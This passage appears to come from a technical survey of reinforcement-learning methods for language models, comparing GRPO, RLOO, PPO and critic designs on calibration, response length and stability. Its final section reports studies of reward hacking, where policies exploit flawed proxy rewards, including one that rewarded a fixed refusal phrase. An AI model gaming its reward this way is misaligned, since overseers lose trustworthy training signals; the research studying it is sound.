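A different distortion remains even in large groups when the reward depends on a chance event that all the responses in a group share. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studies this with forecasts. The policy reads a question with a yes-or-no outcome and states a probability $\hat p$ for yes. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the policy states the true probability.

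Take an event with a true probability of 70%, and a group in which half the forecasts say 0.7 and half say 0.8.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of saying 0.8, mean-centred | +0.067 | −0.203 | −0.014 |
| Advantage of saying 0.8, GRPO | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Mean-centring correctly discourages the overconfident forecast, because the occasional large loss outweighs the frequent small gains. GRPO divides each outcome's rewards by their own spread, so the large loss counts no more than a small gain, and GRPO favours the forecast that puts more probability on the likelier outcome. The same would happen between forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9, and between 0.9 and 0.99.

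Bereket and Leskovec's derivation covers the general case. Let $p$ be the true probability, $r(\hat p,1)$ and $r(\hat p,0)$ the rewards for a forecast if the event does or doesn't happen, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the policy's average rewards in those two cases. For mean-centring, the expected advantage is

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\Big[p\,\big(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\big)+(1-p)\,\big(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\big)\Big]$$

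which is the true advantage times the familiar constant. For GRPO in large groups, it is approximately

$$\frac{p\,\big(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\big)}{\sigma_1+\epsilon}+\frac{(1-p)\,\big(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\big)}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the typical standard deviations within a group for each outcome, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Once the forecasts gather above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ exceeds $\sigma_1$, because $\log(1-\hat p)$ changes faster there than $\log\hat p$. The penalty for overconfidence then loses weight, the policy becomes more confident, and the gap between the two standard deviations widens.

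If the forecasts lie close together, with a spread of $s$, then ignoring $\epsilon$, a forecast that is higher than the average by $d$ has an expected GRPO advantage of $(2p-1)\,d/s$. When the event is more likely than not, this is positive for every above-average forecast, wherever the average lies, so training keeps pushing the forecasts up even after they pass the true probability.

The experiments fit this prediction. The first experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and a minimal policy that picked a value from 0.01 to 0.99. GRPO trained the policy to pick the lowest value for every category with a true probability below 50% and the highest for every category above it. The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, with rewards computed from laboratory results. The calibration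 error below is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Accuracy, simulation | Calibration error, gene task | Accuracy, gene task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO (λ = 1) | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

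Accuracy only measures whether a forecast falls on the correct side of 50%, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Removing the division fixed the problem without adding a critic, so the missing critic was not the cause. PPO's clipping also made no noticeable difference, even with a very narrow limit. On the gene task, GRPO's score on held-out data started to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated a late checkpoint to see where training would end up. Stopping early might have reduced the damage.

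Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis in October 2026 to questions with several possible outcomes. They proved that in large groups, and with the evidence held fixed, GRPO pulls the forecast toward an altered target

$$\tilde q(k)\propto\frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

where $q(k)$ is the correct probability of outcome $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rewards when $k$ occurs. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the rewards vary twice as much when the third outcome occurs, the target becomes 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, which is too confident. If they vary twice as much when the first occurs, it becomes 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which is flatter and puts the wrong outcome on top. The spreads depend on the current policy, so the target moves during training.

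They also trained GLM-4.5-Air, with and without the division, to forecast real events after searching news articles. A fixed scoring rule set the reward by comparing each forecast with the actual outcome. Under both rules they tried, the division made the probabilities steadily worse and left accuracy about the same. The model again became overconfident, so flattening and shifting remain theoretical possibilities.

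Ordinary preference fine-tuning doesn't meet the central condition, because a reward model gives the same response the same score every time. Training could meet it by drawing one of several judges at random for each group. The division would then give a judge that uses a narrow range of scores as much influence as one that uses a wide range, and the policy would no longer maximize the average score. This is an inference from the formula, and neither paper tested it.

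### Is the group baseline biased after all?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, seem to contradict the $(K-1)/K$ result. For rewards of 0 or 1, they compare each mean-centred advantage with $R_i-p$, where $p$ is the policy's true success rate on the prompt. They prove that the estimates are too low on average for hard prompts ($p<0.5$) and too high for easy ones.

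The proof applies only to mixed groups, which contain at least one success and one failure. Consider groups of four on a prompt with a 25% success rate:

| Group | Share of groups | Average group mean | Average error of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | 31.6% | 0 | +0.25 |
| Mixed | 68.0% | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| All succeed | 0.4% | 1 | −0.75 |

A mixed group has at least one success, so on a hard prompt its mean reward tends to be too high and its advantages too low. The errors add up to zero across all groups when each kind is weighted by how often it occurs. Yang and colleagues also say that the bias disappears when the analysis isn't restricted to mixed groups.

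Bay and Yearick focus on mixed groups, where the rewards differ, because a group with equal rewards gives every response an advantage of zero and adds nothing to the update. They estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform in this way on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with recorded success rates. For any one prompt, excluding uniform groups makes the average update larger but doesn't change its direction, because the average over mixed groups is the average over all groups divided by the share that are mixed.

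In the example, a failed response should get an advantage of −0.25. In mixed groups, RLOO gives it −0.43 on average, which is too large a penalty. But 42% of failures occur in groups where every response fails, and RLOO gives those zero, so the average over all failures is still −0.25.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. In the example, a success in a mixed group does get too little, 0.57 on average instead of 0.75, but the shortfall comes from the harmless rescaling and isn't specific to hard prompts. The factor of 3/4 applies to every response on every prompt, and it alone would reduce 0.75 to 0.56. RLOO, which doesn't have the factor, gives the success 0.76, slightly too much.

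Training only on mixed groups can still change how much each prompt counts, depending on how the other groups are replaced. DAPO discards uniform groups, where every response gets the same reward, and draws more prompts to fill the batch. Before any division by the standard deviation, this leaves the prompts' relative weights unchanged, because hard prompts yield fewer mixed groups but a larger average update from each. If training instead resampled the same prompt until it got a mixed group, hard prompts would gain weight. With groups of eight, a prompt with a 5% success rate yields a mixed group about a third of the time, so it would count about three times as much.

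The paper's remedy uses a running record of the policy's accuracy to give hard prompts more weight. It improved results on five mathematics benchmarks, with a checker supplying the reward. The improvement more likely came from emphasizing hard prompts than from correcting a bias, since the average update wasn't biased against them. This explanation would also fit the case for GRPO's own reweighting.

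### Why wrong answers get longer

As *DeepSeekMath* defined it, GRPO also averages the loss over each response's tokens, so each token's effective advantage is $A_i$ divided by the length of the response. Liu and colleagues show that this favours short responses among successes, because each token gets a stronger push, and long responses among failures, because each token gets a weaker penalty. For example, if two responses fail with an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.0058 for a 100-token response and 0.00058 for a 1,000-token response.

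Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. It adds up the tokens' contributions and divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, so every token has the same weight again. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems, where a checker gave a reward of 1 or 0. Responses grew under both methods while the reward was rising, but after it levelled off they kept growing only under GRPO. On the test benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter incorrect answers and had similar accuracy.

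The loss formula may therefore explain some of the growth in response length that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, showed during GRPO training. Many people took that growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports related evidence that models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer responses than models trained only on correct ones, as this explanation predicts. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also notes that trends in response length differ considerably between training algorithms.

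Dividing by length also breaks the baseline proof. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows that for a response of $T$ tokens and a baseline $b$, the average update on a prompt becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac RT\Big]-b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\Big]$$

A positive baseline now pushes the policy toward a lower average of $1/T$, which generally means longer responses, whether they are right or wrong. An accurate baseline doesn't prevent this.

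In extreme cases the update can reduce the reward. Schwab's example has three responses: a 100-token failure with probability 10%, a one-token success with probability 10%, and a 100-token success with probability 80%. The exact baseline is 0.9. The short success gets so much weight that it takes probability from the long one, and the failure also becomes slightly more likely. With these probabilities, the reversal requires the long responses to be about 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also proves that the reversal requires lengths to vary among the successes or among the failures, not just between the two groups. In another simulated task, training with the division lost reward at first but later overtook training without it.

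Using a critic doesn't prevent the length bias, because the bias comes from how the code averages the loss. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divide the loss by response length, as GRPO does, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it. When one of these implementations is compared with Dr. GRPO, a difference in response length may come from this division rather than from the critic.

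## Which methods train more stably, and on which tasks?

A training run is unstable if its reward rises and then collapses, or if a small change in the settings changes the outcome a lot. An unstable run can still produce an accurate model if the collapse comes late in training.

A comparison can show that a critic made the difference only if it holds fixed the reward, the starting model, the number of sampled responses, the tuning effort, and the rule that turns advantages into policy updates. Changing the update rule alone can determine whether training collapses. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) compared two methods without critics in runs that had no learned reward model. GRPO collapsed for most models once it took eight or more updates per batch, while a rule without clipping stayed stable.

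It is harder to check whether the methods were tuned equally well. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) trained several models on human preference data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the GRPO runs used ten times the policy learning rate of the PPO runs. For Gemma 2 2B, PPO also trained for two and a half times as long as GRPO. Such differences can be fair because each method scales its advantages differently, but only if the researchers searched equally hard for good settings for each method.

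Methods that use the same number of responses per update can still differ in how many prompts they use. With 128 responses, a method with a critic can use 128 different prompts, while a group method with eight responses per prompt uses only 16.

### Preference rewards

The best-known case for dropping the critic comes from Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*. They trained Pythia 6.9B to summarize posts, and Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B to hold helpful and harmless dialogues, each time with a learned preference model as the reward. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, then compared the outputs with reference answers. These are the win rates:

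| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic, with bootstrapping | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic, λ = 1 | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | Moving average of all rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | The other response | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | Mean of the other three | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

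The vanilla method in the second row still uses a critic, yet on the Llama dialogue task it closes 20 of the 32 points between PPO and the better RLOO run. Much of PPO's deficit there therefore came from how it used its critic. The vanilla method also drops clipping, but removing clipping hardly changed the reward in a separate test, so bootstrapping is the more likely cause. When Ahmadian and colleagues increased bootstrapping by lowering λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, the reward fell steadily.

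Replacing the critic with a single moving average for all prompts did not hurt performance. This is a poor result for a network that reads the whole prefix, but it fits the later finding that critics barely distinguish one step from another. RLOO improved performance further, but some of that gain may come from drawing two or four responses per prompt, where REINFORCE drew one. RLOO also did worse on one task with four responses than with two, so differences of a few points may be noise.

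Ahmadian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning needs little variance reduction. Earlier reports of REINFORCE failing on language came from policies with random or weak starting weights. A pretrained and fine-tuned model already puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens, so large, erratic updates are rare, and reducing noise isn't worth the bias it adds. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

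The argument is reasonable for the responses in the paper, which averaged about 60 tokens under RLOO in the Llama dialogue runs, but it doesn't show that noise stays low over 10,000 tokens. PPO's responses in the same runs averaged only 16.5 tokens, which suggests that something went wrong with the PPO baseline. A bootstrapping critic that assigns too low a value to unfinished text would shorten responses in this way, but the paper doesn't trace the cause. It also leaves overoptimization of the reward model to future work.

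The few newer comparisons on preference rewards show smaller differences. In Huang and colleagues' runs on preference scores, PPO beat GRPO with three of four starting models and lost with the fourth, and the gap was at most 2.4 points in each case. In Qi and colleagues' rubric experiment, with a language model as judge, BPCO learned faster than Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO eventually reached about the same reward. An ordinary critic, with unbounded predictions and normalized advantages, finished with a slightly lower reward.

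### Why runs collapse

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the update rule matters more for stability than the critic. Its method, SAO, trains agents that use tools over many turns. Generation and training run at the same time, so one response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. When trained this way on mathematics problems with checkable answers, GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps and the critic-based VAPO after about 90.

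SAO ignores any token whose probability ratio falls outside a fixed range, here 0.7 to 6, regardless of the sign of its advantage, whereas PPO's clipping depends on that sign. GRPO, which has no critic, trained stably with SAO's rule, so the lack of a critic had not caused the collapse.

With the rule held fixed, the critic did make a difference. Both methods trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 128 responses per update:

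| Benchmark | GRPO with SAO's rule | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 27.0% | 29.8% |

The two methods performed similarly for about the first 400 steps, and then SAO did better. This comparison is better than most, but it matches the methods by number of responses, which doesn't account for SAO pretraining its critic on a large amount of data and updating it twice per batch.

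The mean of each prompt's eight most recent rewards takes less compute than a critic, but it was not an adequate substitute. When Hou and colleagues used it as the baseline, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 79.8%, slightly below the starting model's 80.4%.

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* by Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), GRPO seems to fail for a reason specific to that method. They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, following the earlier system Search-R1. A rule rewarded the model only if its final answer exactly matched the reference. GRPO often collapsed, while PPO and REINFORCE converged at both model sizes.

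PPO, the stable method with a critic, was no more accurate than REINFORCE or GRPO. For the 7B model, the paper reports overall averages of 43.7% for REINFORCE, 43.3% for GRPO and 42.2% for PPO. But PPO's average weights the seven test sets equally, while the other two average the mean of the four multi-step sets with the mean of the three simple ones. Weighting all seven equally for every method gives 42.5%, 42.2% and 42.2%, which is effectively a tie. For the 3B model, the same calculation puts PPO last at 29.7%, behind REINFORCE at 32.8% and GRPO at 32.0%.

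The comparison was also uneven. PPO sampled one response per prompt while the other methods sampled five, and the stated batch size was 512 for all of them. If that figure counts prompts, PPO trained on a fifth as many responses. Xu and colleagues attribute GRPO's collapses to its noisy group baseline and REINFORCE's stability to the lack of one. But according to their appendix, REINFORCE also used its five responses to estimate a baseline. The experiment therefore doesn't show why GRPO collapsed.

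The methods taught different search habits. The 7B model trained with PPO searched about twice per question, whether the question was simple or hard. With REINFORCE and GRPO, it searched about once for simple questions and more often for hard ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that a biased critic failed to penalize redundant searches. But an exact-match reward doesn't penalize them either, so even a perfect critic would not discourage a search that leaves the chance of a correct answer unchanged.

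### Length and batch size

The most controlled comparison is that of Wei and colleagues, who gave PPO and GRPO the same update rule, starting policy and number of responses and then varied the batch size. Their account of the results starts from the direction of the update. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine similarity between the estimated gradient and the true one is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

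Here $c$ measures how closely the method's average update aligns with the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match. $\nu$ is the variance from a single response divided by the squared length of the average update. Larger batches reduce this noise but can't raise the similarity above $c$.

Suppose PPO's critic adds bias but reduces noise, giving PPO $c=0.6$ and $\nu=500$, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$. With 128 responses, PPO has the higher similarity, 0.27 compared with 0.18, but with 8,192 responses GRPO does, 0.82 compared with 0.58. The two methods are equal at about 1,470 responses.

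Longer tasks move the crossover point. The gradient for one response sums a term for every action, so with a final reward between 0 and 1, the upper bound on the gradient's variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. If both values of $\nu$ grow tenfold, so does the crossover, to about 14,700 responses.

The results mostly follow this pattern. The table covers two simulated control tasks with programmed rewards, math problems with an answer checker, and computer terminal tasks in which a verifier rewarded the agents. A lower α means the method relies more on the critic.

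| Task | PPO with α = 0.1 | PPO with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 responses | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot), 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 |
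| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 |
| Terminal agents | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 |

In the control tasks, the group method was Dr. GRPO. The critics in every task were privileged, which may have made them better than ordinary critics. The terminal result comes from one training run per setting. In the language-model runs, stale samples and a different optimizer also weaken the link between gradient direction and progress, so the formula explains those runs less directly.

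*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025), a rougher study of control tasks, reached a similar conclusion about task length. It compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler baselines on five standard tasks with programmed rewards, using ten random seeds for each configuration. PPO with a learned critic clearly outperformed the others on every task except CartPole, a short task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. On CartPole, PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse, perhaps from too many updates.

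Their comparison changed more than the critic. PPO updated after 128 steps in each environment, while the critic-free methods updated only after whole episodes. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so PPO made nearly eight times as many updates from the same amount of experience. PPO also discounted later rewards slightly, and the critic-free methods failed on HalfCheetah until the researchers lowered their discount factor too. Wei and colleagues' cleaner runs still support the conclusion about long tasks, at least for critics that don't bootstrap heavily.

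The two studies of group size reached opposite results. De Oliveira and colleagues found that smaller groups did better, while Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found that larger groups made training steadier and more accurate on Countdown, a number puzzle with checkable answers. The studies formed their groups differently. Lian grouped responses to the same puzzle, so each extra response improved the estimate of that puzzle's difficulty. De Oliveira and colleagues, who studied control tasks, grouped unrelated episodes from parallel environments, and enlarging the group did not make those episodes comparable.

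Even when responses share a prompt, the benefit of sampling more responses shrinks quickly. *Le Critique* calculates that for a prompt with a 50% success rate, going from eight responses to sixteen lowers the baseline's standard error from 0.19 to 0.13. If the total number of responses is fixed, doubling the responses per prompt also halves the number of prompts.

### How good the critic has to be

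Results are mixed on single-turn mathematics problems. Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO, using the same update rule, the same total number of responses and rewards from a checker. BPCO did better with a 1.5B model and one of two 30B models, and about equally well with the other. On the 30B model where BPCO did better, training with an ordinary critic brought no progress on AIME 2025 after the first 100 steps. So whether a critic did better than a group baseline depended on details of the critic's design.

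BPCO's advantage over Dr. GRPO may also come from training on more prompts per iteration. It drew one response per prompt, while Dr. GRPO drew 16, so each iteration included 16 times as many different prompts. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this variety from that of better credit assignment.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, got the opposite result with a less prepared critic. They reproduced SAO on a 4B model without its critic pretraining and compared it with GRPO, again with right-or-wrong rewards. The figures are accuracy gaps averaged over three years of AIME:

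| Training step | Single-turn mathematics | Mathematics with a Python tool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | GRPO ahead by 9.9 points | GRPO ahead by 6.0 points |
| 500 | GRPO ahead by 1.7 points | Critic ahead by 1.4 points |

When policy updates began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on the single-turn mathematics task and −5 on the tool task, so the variance of its errors was about four and six times that of its targets. Bai and colleagues attribute the early deficit to these large errors. Their explanation fits the tool task, where the policy trained with the critic lagged from the start. It fits the single-turn task less well, because the gap in training accuracy opened only after about 50 steps, when explained variance was already positive.

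They also suggest that tools change the outcome because a run with a tool has more parts for the critic to tell apart than a single written solution does. Such a run includes a plan, several calls and perhaps a late mistake, all of which share one final reward. However, the final lead is only 1.4 points, and training on the two tasks started from different versions of the model.

One method starts with group advantages and switches to the critic once the critic predicts well enough. During the group phase, the critic learns to predict how far each response's reward is from the group's mean, so it can't lower its loss just by predicting the difficulty of the prompt. The combined method matched or beat GRPO early in training and finished higher.

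TETHER, a method from *Le Critique*, makes the transition gradual. It draws a group of responses and uses the baseline

$$b_t=(1-\rho)\,b^{\mathrm{LOO}}+\rho\,V_\phi(s_t)$$

where $b^{\mathrm{LOO}}$ is RLOO's baseline. The weight ρ starts at 0. After each batch, TETHER finds the ρ that would have predicted the rewards best and moves its running average toward that number. It uses the new value only on the next batch, because fitting ρ to a response's own reward would break the independence condition.

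If the errors of the two baselines are independent and average zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_b$ for the group and $\sigma_V$ for the critic, the best weight is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_V^2}$$

At the start of a response with a 50% chance of success, a baseline from three other responses has a standard error of 0.29. ρ should then be about 0.79 if the critic's typical error is 0.15, but only 0.19 if the error is 0.6.

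All the experiments used 4B models and rewards from checkers. TETHER earned more reward than the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It did better than the group mean on generated puzzles and formal proofs, about equally well on predicting a program's input or output, and worse on Sudoku.

The Sudoku results fit poorly with the idea that critics suit tasks with many turns. Responses could run to 32,000 tokens, yet the ordinary critic did worse than the group mean. Even so, TETHER's ρ settled at its highest value on Sudoku. The critic had only 20 steps of pretraining, and *Le Critique* suggests that a bad critic early in training slowed the policy's learning in ways that later accuracy could not make up for. The high ρ also needn't mean that the critic was accurate. Late in a long puzzle, the chance of success may be far from the group mean, so even a mediocre critic can predict the reward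 better than the mean does.

Like these tests, VinePPO's results on mathematics suggest that accurate value estimates within a response help, but that a standard critic doesn't reliably provide them.

### Which developers still train a critic?

SAO was part of the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues give two practical reasons for keeping a critic in this setting. Agents' runs vary enormously in length, so the faster responses in a group go out of date before the slowest finishes. Some environments also give feedback on only one attempt per task, so there is no group to compare.

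In a simulated writing task, a language model judged quality and style, and the preferred style changed twice during training. After each change, the reward recovered faster with a critic than with the mean of the last 128 rewards as the baseline, which still reflected the old preference. The test didn't include a group baseline, which would adapt at once but needs several responses to each prompt.

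Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, to save memory, keep the code simple and avoid unreliable value estimates. The recipe that Xu and colleagues recommend for search agents also has no critic. In other 2026 work, *T1* trains a full-size critic for terminal agents, and Bai and colleagues, at the retailer JD.com, use a critic after the initial group phase. Mistral's experiments in *Le Critique* are a research comparison and don't show how the company trains its products.

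Wei and colleagues estimate that a critic is worth its extra computation when the budget is small. Once batches are large enough for GRPO to reach the same accuracy, it does so with less computation. Hou and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to preference fine-tuning without agents, or to tasks with shorter responses. Short chat replies finish at more similar times, and a developer can usually sample several per prompt, which weakens both of their practical reasons for using a critic.

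## Does a critic make a model more or less likely to exploit its reward?

A good critic helps a policy learn faster, including how to exploit flaws in its reward. A bad critic may ruin a training run before the policy has exploited the reward much. None of the experiments discussed below varies only the critic while keeping the same flawed reward, so the evidence on which effect is stronger is indirect, coming from comparisons between whole methods and from experiments without a critic.

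### How researchers measure exploitation

A rising reward doesn't show whether the policy is improving or exploiting a flaw in the reward. Researchers therefore train against one score, the proxy, and evaluate the results with something more reliable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human judgement, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold model. The gold model's labels on 100,000 pairs of responses were used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against a proxy while scoring its responses with the gold model.

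The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in the reinforcement learning runs roughly followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The gold score is back at its starting level at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the decline began.

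These runs all used PPO, so they all had a critic. Because Gao and colleagues varied the reward model, the policy and the KL penalty but not the critic, their curves can't show whether the critic made exploitation worse. They also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The two methods looked very different at equal KL divergence and much more alike at equal proxy scores. A critic might also change how far a policy moves from the initial model for each point of reward, so the fairest test would compare the gold scores of policies trained with and without a critic when their proxy scores are equal.

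Many later papers use a language model as the judge. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* checked its judge on 200 comparisons. Two of the paper's authors preferred the trained policy's response to the reference in 70.0% and 71.5% of them, and the judge preferred it in 68.5%. The judge agreed with each author on about 75% of individual examples, and the two authors agreed with each other on 78%.

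A response can get a low score from the judge even if producing it earned the policy no extra reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore use a narrower measure in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They keep only the responses that the training reward scores above the starting model's response to the same prompt, and count how many of those a stronger model classifies as exploitation. This could help separate a critic's errors from a reward's, because a habit that earned no extra reward would lower overall quality without raising this measure.

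### Learned rewards with and without a critic

The closest comparison is in *Reward Shaping*, which trained four base models on human preference data with a learned reward model. It used two methods with a critic, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), which omits PPO's clipping, and one without, GRPO. A language model judged how often each policy's responses beat those of the supervised starting model. These are the results with the reward model's raw score as the reward:

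| Base model | PPO (critic) | A2C (critic) | GRPO (no critic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Exploitation after about 10,000 steps | Exploitation, then collapse to a 40% win rate | Stable, with slight exploitation late on |
| Gemma 2 9B | Exploitation, then collapse to a 0% win rate | Exploitation, then collapse to a 0% win rate | Slight exploitation late on |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exploitation, then collapse | Neither | Steady exploitation; win rate fell from 68% to 52% |
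| Qwen3 4B | Neither | Neither, but little improvement | Neither; win rate reached about 84% |

Exploitation happened in runs with and without a critic, but all the collapses happened in runs with one. Exploitation here means that the reward rose while the win rate fell or stalled, and collapse means that both fell. The A2C run on Gemma 2 2B went through both. Its reward climbed from about 4.5 to 5.5 as the win rate declined, then dropped to 1.7. Successful exploitation would not cut the reward by two thirds, so the drop must have another cause.

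The uneven learning rates and run lengths weaken the comparison for two of the models. On Llama, GRPO's learning rate was twenty times A2C's, which could explain why GRPO exploited the reward and A2C didn't. On Gemma 2 2B, GRPO's shorter run ended before the point where PPO began to exploit the reward, although GRPO had the higher learning rate.

Gemma 2 9B gives the best comparison, because PPO and GRPO used the same policy learning rate and number of prompts. The PPO run, which used a critic, went much worse. However, GRPO sampled several responses per prompt, and PPO's critic started as a copy of the reward model and was used with λ = 0.95, the combination that made responses shrink in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs. The result may therefore reflect this critic's setup more than critics in general. Repeating the PPO run with λ = 1, or with a critic trained in advance on the starting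 policy's responses, would help test this.

### Do bounded rewards work by steadying the critic?

The main proposal in *Reward Shaping* is to replace the raw score $r$ with

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}$ is the reward model's score for one of $M$ responses from the starting model, and σ is the logistic function. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the new response to the reference. It lies between 0 and 1 and flattens out at the top. A response that scores 2 points above the reference gets 0.88, and one that scores 6 points above gets 0.998.

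The paper argues that large rewards make returns more variable and therefore harder for the critic to predict, and that the critic's errors then cause erratic advantages and overly aggressive updates. In its PPO runs, the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with the bounded reward.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model, Gemma 2 2B trained with PPO on the raw score had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% against the supervised model. With the bounded reward, the win rate was 70.8%. The model trained on the raw score answered one request for presentation slides with a string of vaguely aerospace-related words.

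The theorem offered in support adds little because its bound is so loose. It caps the variance of the return at $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where γ is the discount factor, which comes to one million for the γ = 0.999 used in the experiments. A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound, since the final reward lies between 0 and 1 and its own variance therefore can't exceed 0.25, whatever γ is.

The bounded reward could help either by steadying the critic or by giving the policy less reason to chase extreme scores. The paper's calibration test supports the second explanation. The reward model's preference probabilities tracked the judge's win rates up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. A reward that flattens near the top gives the policy little to gain where the reward model is least reliable, which would be useful even with a perfect critic.

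Bounding the reward also isn't enough to prevent exploitation. One alternative clipped each score to within one standard deviation of a running average, and its win rate was 0.0%. Those limits rise with the policy's scores, so the policy can keep gaining reward by pushing its scores higher. Another alternative rescaled scores by their running minimum and maximum and had a win rate of 67.0%.

The paper's evidence for the critic explanation is that the bounded reward made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which undoes much of the bounded reward's flattening of high scores. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 5 and 6 points above the reference. Their bounded rewards are 0.993 and 0.998, almost equal, but in a group of two GRPO still gives them advantages of −1 and +1. PPO normalizes across a whole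 batch, so a tiny difference on one prompt stays small if rewards on other prompts vary more. A better test would be to try the bounded reward with Dr. GRPO, which has no critic and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the benefit were as large there as under PPO, the critic could not be the main reason for it.

### A refusal phrase worth five points

Yao and colleagues compared how quickly three methods exploit a deliberately bad reward. None trains a critic, so the experiment doesn't test critics directly, but it shows how much the choice of baseline and scaling might matter.

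They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, on 500 questions, some harmless and some risky. A rule gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase, +1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, and it deducted points from responses longer than 15 words. The score did not depend on whether the question was harmless. A much larger model then classified whether responses to a separate set of questions exploited the reward.

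| Method | Share of responses classified as exploitation |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across model sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across model sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B |

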